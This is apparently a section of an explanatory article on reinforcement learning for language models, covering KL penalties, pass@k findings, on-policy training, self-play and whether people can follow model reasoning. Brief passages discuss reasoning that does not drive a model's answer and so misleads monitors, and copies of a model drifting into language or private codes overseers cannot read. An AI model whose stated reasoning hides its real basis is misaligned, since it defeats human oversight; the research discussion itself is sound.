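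The base models' results could be inflated by lucky guesses, where a model reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. To check this, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing is unlikely to explain much of the pattern there. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two competition problems.

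Language models trained without a KL penalty still stayed within the range of their base models, so the penalty doesn't seem to be what keeps them there. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, DAPO's model and another model trained without the penalty both solved fewer problems than their base models when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues also ran six training algorithms without the penalty. The results differed little, and every trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

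A more likely cause is that in this kind of training, the model learns only from its own answers. If a correct solution has a probability of one in a thousand, it appears in only about 0.8% of groups of eight sampled answers, and training can't reward it until it appears. Similarly, Diplodocus could not play a move that was not on its list of candidates. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of eight improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

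The same researchers also tested GRPO with a penalty weight of 0.001. It reached about the same pass@1 as without the penalty, but a much lower pass@128. This is surprising because the ideal optimum keeps every correct method in proportion, which should preserve the model's range. It also seems to conflict with the NVIDIA result, in which a penalty preserved variety. However, the NVIDIA researchers used a tenth of the weight, started from a model that had already learned to reason, and measured entropy instead of solved problems. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's entropy to match its base model's, it still solved fewer problems over many attempts, so similar entropy does not guarantee a similar range. One test at one weight is too little to conclude that the penalty generally narrows a model's range, but it does not support the idea that the penalty protects that range.

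### How much the result says about new abilities

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training helps a model find correct solutions the base model could already produce more efficiently, but doesn't create new ones. This conclusion depends on how many attempts a model gets before it counts as unable to solve a problem. They acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any solution, and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic limit.

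Even 128 attempts are of little use to somebody who can't check the answers. For that person, raising the success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to nine in ten may matter as much as a new ability. The difference grows when a task combines several problems, as in the Diplomacy example with 20 critical decisions.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds more directly. The method uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then continues with reinforcement learning. Pass@1 and pass@256 both rose for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Training that includes reinforcement learning can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve. But the teacher supplied ideas missing from the model's own attempts, which agrees with Yue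 and colleagues' finding that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger one.

The models in Yue and colleagues' main mathematics tests had 7 to 32 billion parameters and were trained with methods from early 2025, so the results don't show what larger models or longer training could achieve. They suggest that dropping the penalty isn't enough to produce new abilities. Training also has to introduce solutions unfamiliar to the model, through a teacher, better exploration or more varied tasks.

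### Staying close to the base model without a penalty

A penalized model may stay close to its reference because of the training method rather than the penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. Some copies learned by imitating given answers, and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier abilities and had moved less far from the original model.

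To find out why, the researchers built a small image-recognition task. The network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so every even digit is a correct answer to a picture of a 4. Suppose the network initially answers that picture with "4" with probability 0.48, "0" with probability 0.02 and odd digits otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers. If it only removes the odd answers, the probabilities of "4" and "0" become 0.96 and 0.04, a divergence of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats from the initial probabilities. Training the network to imitate labels that are always "0" would also make it perfectly accurate, but with a divergence of $\ln(1/0.02)\approx3.9$ nats.

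Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the fully successful policy that diverges least from the starting point. The penalized optimum approaches the same policy as $\beta$ approaches zero. *On-policy* training, in which the model learns from its own current outputs, is important to this result. In their experiments, two on-policy methods stayed close to the base model and two methods that used fixed data moved further away, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

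A fair test of the penalty therefore needs an unpenalized run for comparison. Otherwise, researchers could credit the penalty with preserving abilities that on-policy training would have preserved anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy training moves a model less far than imitation does, which is compatible with the DAPO researchers' observation that training for long reasoning moves a model far from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that nobody knows whether their result holds for the largest models.

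An anchor may still be needed in Diplomacy, because the theorem assumes that each answer's reward stays fixed throughout training. In self-play, the value of an action changes as the other copies change. Lewis and colleagues' bargaining agents learned from their own conversations, but their language still drifted when both copies learned at once.

### Can people still follow the reasoning?

A checker that scores only the final answer does not reward clear reasoning. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without a KL penalty a model may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. This is plausible because the penalty applies to every token, not just the answer. But the failures that developers describe often have other causes.

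DAPO reports gibberish and repeated words in very long answers and attributes them to the way GRPO averages over tokens. GRPO gives each answer the same total weight, so a token in an answer of 10,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as one in an answer of 1,000. Nonsense in a long answer then has little effect on training. Giving every token the same weight made the growth in length healthier, and DAPO did not need to bring back the KL penalty.

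The NVIDIA model had a similar problem even with a penalty. In the third stage of training, its answers suddenly became longer because it repeated itself and failed to stop. The researchers then subtracted reward for answers that didn't end properly, which made the model's answers modestly shorter. Neither group tested whether a stronger KL penalty would have worked as well. Still, the two cases show that a weak penalty doesn't prevent unreadable output and that developers can correct some kinds directly.

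A model may also write sensible reasoning that had little influence on its answer, which would make the reasoning useless to anyone who monitors the model by reading it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to ensure that the reasoning affects the answer or that others can verify it. A KL penalty would not ensure this either. It can keep the text similar to the reference model's, but the reference model's reasoning may have the same fault.

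### Self-play between language models

Self-play brings language models closer to the situation in Diplomacy, because each copy's results depend on what another copy does. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three two-player zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and a negotiation game. They had one model play both sides and set the KL penalty to zero.

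Training on the games improved the models' results on other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no problems from those tests. The same model reached only 39.7% when it was instead trained to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model had won.

Self-play also worked better than training against a fixed opponent. A model that trained against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its progress on other tasks levelled off once it had found weaknesses in its opponent to exploit. BRBot and the bargaining agent built by Lewis and colleagues had the same disadvantage, because they also learned against a fixed partner.

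In one version trained without a penalty, the model stopped reasoning. Its explanations shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than a move such as "bet", and its score in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. The researchers prevented this without a KL penalty by comparing each result with the average for the same game and side. For example, if a win counts as 1, a loss counts as $-1$, and the first player usually wins 60% of the games, the first player's average is 0.2. A win as first player then counts as $+0.8$ and a loss as $-1.2$. This removes the advantage of moving first from the training signal and makes the updates less erratic. With this change, the length of the answers stayed stable.

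The model's language apparently remained understandable. The published excerpts are in ordinary English, and another language model could sort the reasoning into types such as working through cases or calculating expected values. But the researchers did not test how well people could follow the reasoning.

Self-play should need an anchor least in two-player zero-sum games, since no player has to share a convention with the opponent. The program also passes only the chosen action to the game, so neither copy of the model can gain by inventing a private code in its reasoning. As with DORA in two-player Diplomacy, what the model learned worked against opponents it had not trained with. The version trained on all three games won 59.5% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, averaged over those three games and three new ones, compared with 18.7% for the base model.

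The self-play model did worst in negotiation of the three training games. It won 33.2% of its negotiation games against the same opponent, compared with 15.6% for the base model and 46.2% for an ordinary instruction-tuned version. Negotiation may depend more than the other two games on familiarity with how other people bargain, but the self-play and instruction-tuned models differ in too many ways to be sure. Bo Liu and colleagues leave cooperative games for future work, though these would better test the lesson from Diplomacy.

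### Where the lesson from Diplomacy applies

When a task is graded only on the answer, the model has no partner whose conventions it must share. A proof checker or a set of software tests accepts an unfamiliar method as readily as a familiar one. The experiments give little reason to keep a model close to human text just to raise its score on such tasks. In the one direct comparison, the penalty made almost no difference to accuracy on single attempts. A light penalty may still make training more stable, but the reference for it can be a recent copy of the model.

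The same lesson applies when people need more than a model's final answer. A programmer maintaining code the model wrote needs to understand its structure, and a supervisor checking for cheating needs to understand the model's reasoning. Both rely on conventions that an automatic checker ignores. The risk is greater when copies of a model exchange messages and earn a reward only for succeeding together, because their language can then change without reducing the reward.

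In these cases, a fixed reference model can preserve conventions that the reward leaves out. It has to be trained on text that the intended readers understand, and it will also discourage some useful departures from that text. The alternative is to include the reader in the training. Prover-verifier games, which Bo Liu and colleagues mention among related work, use adversarial training to make a model's output more legible. A model trained this way could use unfamiliar methods as long as it explained them clearly.
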